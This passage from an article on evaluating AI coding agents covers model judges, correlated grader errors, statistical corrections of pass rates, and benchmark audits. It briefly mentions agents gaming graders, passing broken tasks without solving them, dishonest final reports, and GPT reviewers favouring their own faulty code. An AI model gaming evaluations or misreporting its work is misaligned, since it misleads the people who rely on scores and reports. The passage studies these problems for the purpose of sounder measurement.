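| A perfect reviewer settles disagreements | 6% | 0.5% | 94.3% | 52.8% |

Requiring patches to pass both the tests and the judge, instead of the tests alone, cuts the wrong patches accepted from 200 to 60 but raises the right patches rejected from 50 to 145. A company that merges patches automatically might accept that trade. A leaderboard, however, is supposed to report how often the agent succeeds, which is 50% of the time, and none of the pass rates in the table equals that. The average of the tests' and judge's pass rates, 58.8%, doesn't match it either.

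The benefit also depends on how good the agent is. If only a tenth of its patches were right and the graders' error rates stayed the same, requiring both graders to accept a patch would raise the share of accepted patches that are right from 34.5% to 61.3%. More than a third of the accepted patches would still be wrong.

The last row looks best because the reviewer never makes a mistake. The reviewer has to check the 520 patches, about a quarter of the total, on which the tests and the judge disagree. If the reviewer were wrong about a tenth of these, 9.8% of the wrong patches would be accepted, and 90.9% of the accepted patches would be right.

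### When graders make the same mistake

Independence is the weakest assumption in the example. If other code relies on `unique_sorted` leaving the original list unchanged, but the request doesn't mention this, then tests written from the request and a judge reading it will both accept a function that rearranges the original list.

Suppose a tenth of the wrong patches break an unstated requirement like this one, and both graders accept every patch in that tenth. The graders' overall error rates stay the same, and their errors on the remaining patches are independent. If a patch must pass both graders, 12.2% of the wrong patches are then accepted, twice as many as before, and the share of accepted patches that are right falls from 93.4% to 87.5%.

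In the extreme case, the judge accepts every wrong patch that the tests accept and rejects every right patch that the tests reject. Requiring a patch to pass both graders then lets through 20% of the wrong patches and rejects 10% of the right ones. Of the accepted patches, 81.8% are right, a slightly smaller share than with the tests alone.

Model judges do share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then *k* judges carry about as much information as

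*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. An evaluator who adds a fourth or fifth model to a panel should therefore expect little improvement.

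The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8 effective votes, so their errors overlapped less than the models' did. Kohli's questions did not involve code, and many were deliberately included because people disagree on them. Tests and a model judge probably share fewer errors than two models do, because the tests run the code. An evaluator can measure the overlap by having people label a sample of patches and counting the wrong ones that both graders accept. In the invented example, a rate well above 6% would show that the errors are not independent.

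### Deciding when to escalate

Scale AI's audit sends a case to another model when its two judges disagree. A variant that needs fewer model calls starts with one judge and sends on only the cases in which that judge has low confidence. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to do this with a statistical guarantee.

Their judge compares two responses, and each verdict gets a confidence score. They calculate the score by prompting the judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and measuring how much its answers agree. They then use a labelled sample to choose the lowest confidence at which to trust the judge. They start with a very strict threshold and relax it for as long as they can be confident that the judge's disagreement with people stays below a chosen limit. Cases below the threshold go to a stronger model with its own threshold.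 If no model is confident enough, the case gets no verdict.

With 500 labelled examples and a target of 90% agreement on comparisons of summaries, the procedure met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials. It gave a verdict on 55.7% of the comparisons. A threshold for GPT-4 chosen from the observed disagreement, with no allowance for chance, met the target in only 47.5% of trials.

The guarantee covers agreement with most annotators on cases like those in the sample. If the annotators and the judge rely on the same incomplete request, they can agree and both be wrong. The cases without a verdict are probably harder than the rest, so a leaderboard score that excludes them doesn't measure success on the whole benchmark. Evaluators who exclude them should have people review at least a random sample of them.

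### Correcting a judge's pass rate

An evaluator can estimate an agent's overall success rate even if some verdicts are wrong, as long as they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of correct patches it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong patches it rejects. The judge in the invented example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70.

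The judge's observed pass rate includes right patches that it accepted and wrong patches that it missed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The judge passes 60% of the patches, so the corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%. If it passed 48% of another agent's patches, that agent's corrected rate would be 30%. The corrected rates would then differ by 20 percentage points, although the judge's pass rates differ by only 12.

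*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge with the same error rates gives raw scores that are too high for agents that succeed less than 75% of the time and too low for better ones. METR's adjustment of maintainers' merge rates is a special case of the formula. It divides by 0.68, which assumes that maintainers have a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, meaning they never accept a patch that should be refused.

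Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Let *p* be the observed rate, θ the true rate, *s*₁ the sensitivity and *s*₀ the specificity. If the judge grades *n* runs, and the labelled sample has *m*₁ right and *m*₀ wrong patches, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*s*₀(1 − *s*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m*₁] / (*s*₀ + *s*₁ − 1)².

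With 1,000 judged runs and 200 labelled ones, half of them right, the corrected estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% ± 10 points. The raw score of 60% would have an interval of only ± 3 points, which excludes the true rate. If the evaluator ignored the judge and used only the 200 human labels, the interval would be ± 7 points, so with this judge the corrected estimate is less precise than the labels alone.

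Lee and colleagues found the same problem with all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots' answers. Their formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right more than about 85% of the time before the correction can beat human labels alone. They also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but the observed rate in that example is 30%, which corrects to zero. At an observed rate of 60%, the same judge would need roughly 640 labels.

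### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the labels. It measures the judge's average error on the labelled runs and subtracts it from the judge's pass rate on the others:

estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled runs − (judge's rate − human rate on labelled runs).

If the judge passes 60% of both sets and people pass 50% of the labelled set, the estimate is 60% − (60% − 50%) = 50%. An improved version, PPI++, starts from the human pass rate and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's two pass rates. If the judge is unreliable, λ is near zero and the judge has little influence on the estimate. For the invented judge, the best λ is about 0.52.

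The variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) give these results for 1,000 judged runs and 200 labelled ones:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 60% | ± 3.0 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 50% | ± 10.3 points |
| Human labels alone | 50% | ± 6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ± 6.8 points |
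| PPI++ with the best λ | 50% | ± 5.7 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction. The gain over human labels alone is smaller. In this example, an evaluator without a judge would need about 290 labels to match PPI++, so the judge saves about a third of the reviewers' work. Much larger savings may not be possible. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can save more than half of the labels if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

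Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled runs to be a random sample of the runs under evaluation. The older correction, as Lee and colleagues stress, can use a labelled set whose share of correct patches differs from that of the runs under evaluation. With this correction, an evaluator can label one set and reuse it for every agent, but only if the judge is equally accurate on every agent's work.

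*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing one labelled set between two models can reverse their comparison and give a confident result in favour of the worse one. The study summarises a judge by Youden's *J*, which Cuadron and Gupta used for code reviewers and which is also the denominator of the correction. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's.

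Coding evaluations can fail in the same way. In BOBA-Bench, the GPT reviewers accepted incorrect code far more often when it was their own than when it came from other models, so their specificity depended on whose code they were reviewing. The best reviewer had a *J* of 0.15. Because the correction divides by *J*, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of six or seven points in the corrected estimate. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's *J* with its uncertainty and, when *J* is low, treating every corrected estimate with caution instead of looking for a better formula.

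None of these methods can correct mistakes in the labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested a judge of code quality on 54 labelled sets of files, but people had scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those 15 had labelled the rest. The paper admits this is a real weakness, since its agreement figures mostly compare one model with another.

### Choosing a grader for each property

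Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by giving each grader a question that it is well placed to answer:

| Property | Main grader | What that grader can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Right output for particular inputs | Tests written from the stated requirements | Inputs that nobody tested |
| A property that holds for every permitted input | Machine-checked proof | A specification that is wrong or vacuous |
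| No forbidden changes | Comparison of files before and after, with host records of edits during the run | Changes outside the files it monitors |
| Honest final report | Model judge that compares the closing message with the recorded commands and outputs | Events missing from the record |
| Maintainability | Maintainers, with a model judge for narrow questions | Faults that appear only when the code runs |

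Requiring a pass from every grader makes sense for properties the user insisted on, such as leaving the tests unchanged. Maintainability is usually a matter of degree, so it should have its own score. If a benchmark averages that score with others, the evaluator should publish the weights and let readers change them.

Some properties need two graders. Even with a proof, a person needs to compare its specification with the request. When honesty is graded, a program can first extract every test command and its result from the trajectory, so the judge only has to decide whether the agent's message agrees with them.

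### Auditing both passes and failures

Audits of coding benchmarks, such as the one by Luo and colleagues, tend to concentrate on patches that passed. This is appropriate for finding exploitation, but it can only lower an agent's score, because auditors never review correct patches that the graders rejected.

The evaluator can estimate the true success rate by sampling both groups:

true rate = pass rate × share of passes that are right + failure rate × share of failures that are right.

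In the invented example, requiring both graders to pass a solution gives a pass rate of 45.75%. Of the solutions that pass, 93.4% are correct, so auditing only the passes would give a success rate of 42.75%. But 13.4% of the solutions that fail are also correct, which adds 7.25 points and brings the success rate to 50%.

The sample should be random within each group and include cases on which all the graders agreed. Reviewing only disagreements would miss every wrong patch that all the graders accepted. Mixing passes with failures and hiding the original verdicts also helps keep reviewers from just confirming those verdicts. Small samples can rule out only high error rates. If reviewers find no mistakes in 60 randomly chosen passes, the true share of mistakes could still be almost 5%.

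### A checklist for benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues drew up their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts, after studying 17 benchmarks. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. The third part covers reporting. Its 13 items include statistical significance, guidance on interpreting the results, and scores for a non-AI baseline and a trivial agent.

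Of ten well-known benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. Running a trivial agent is a particularly easy way to test a benchmark. In 38% of the tasks in τ-bench's airline section, the request is impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and the grader checks only that the agent left the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o scored.

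The checklist also recommends estimating the effect of flaws the builders cannot remove. Zhu and colleagues did this for BIRD, a benchmark of database queries with errors in its reference answers. Once they allowed for those errors, the system in 38th place could have belonged anywhere from 27th to 49th.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, reports on its own benchmark against the checklist. A separate agent computes every score with a standard evaluator, and an auditing agent checks each trajectory for gaming. The researchers compared the auditing agent's judgments with human judgment. The main gap the paper reports is the lack of a human researcher's score for comparison.

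### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a simple norm: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Companies use benchmark scores to choose tools and plan teams, often without knowing about the faults in the tests. The trail would accompany the score and report:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed;
- which interface details the tests require without stating them;
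- what the builders did to limit leaks of tasks and solutions;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

OpenAI's two reversals show why the details are needed. It published its findings about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but, as Ganhotra points out, not its labels for individual tasks, so outsiders cannot remove the broken tasks and recalculate old scores. Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, for example, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE but gave no information about the test's contents or how anyone had checked it.

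For the invented agent, the trail could also include that 57.5% of the patches passed the tests, that people labelled a random sample of 200 runs, and that the estimated success rate is 50% ± 5.7 points. A reader would learn much more from this than from the 57.5% alone.

Human review is the main expense. Labelling 200 runs would take about 105 hours at the pace of the experts who graded work for the 2024 agent judge. PPI++ and the *J* statistic need fresh labels for each new agent. A full BenchShield analysis of five attempts at each of 500 tasks would cost $12,500 to $25,000. A university group that maintains a free benchmark may not be able to afford this, though large companies easily can.

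Disclosure can also weaken the benchmark, because a public list of broken tasks and unstated requirements may end up in the training data of later models and help them pass tasks without solving them. To limit this, benchmark builders can add the missing requirements to the task descriptions, which every agent sees, and let an outside auditor examine private tasks and publish only the totals.

An audit also goes out of date as agents improve. In Rajan's experiment, an audit that used only the older Claude model would have missed many of the weaknesses the newer one found. The checklist takes less work because the builders can complete much of it while they design the benchmark. But its yes-or-no items give a serious fault the same weight as a minor one, and builders who assess their own work have an incentive to score it generously.
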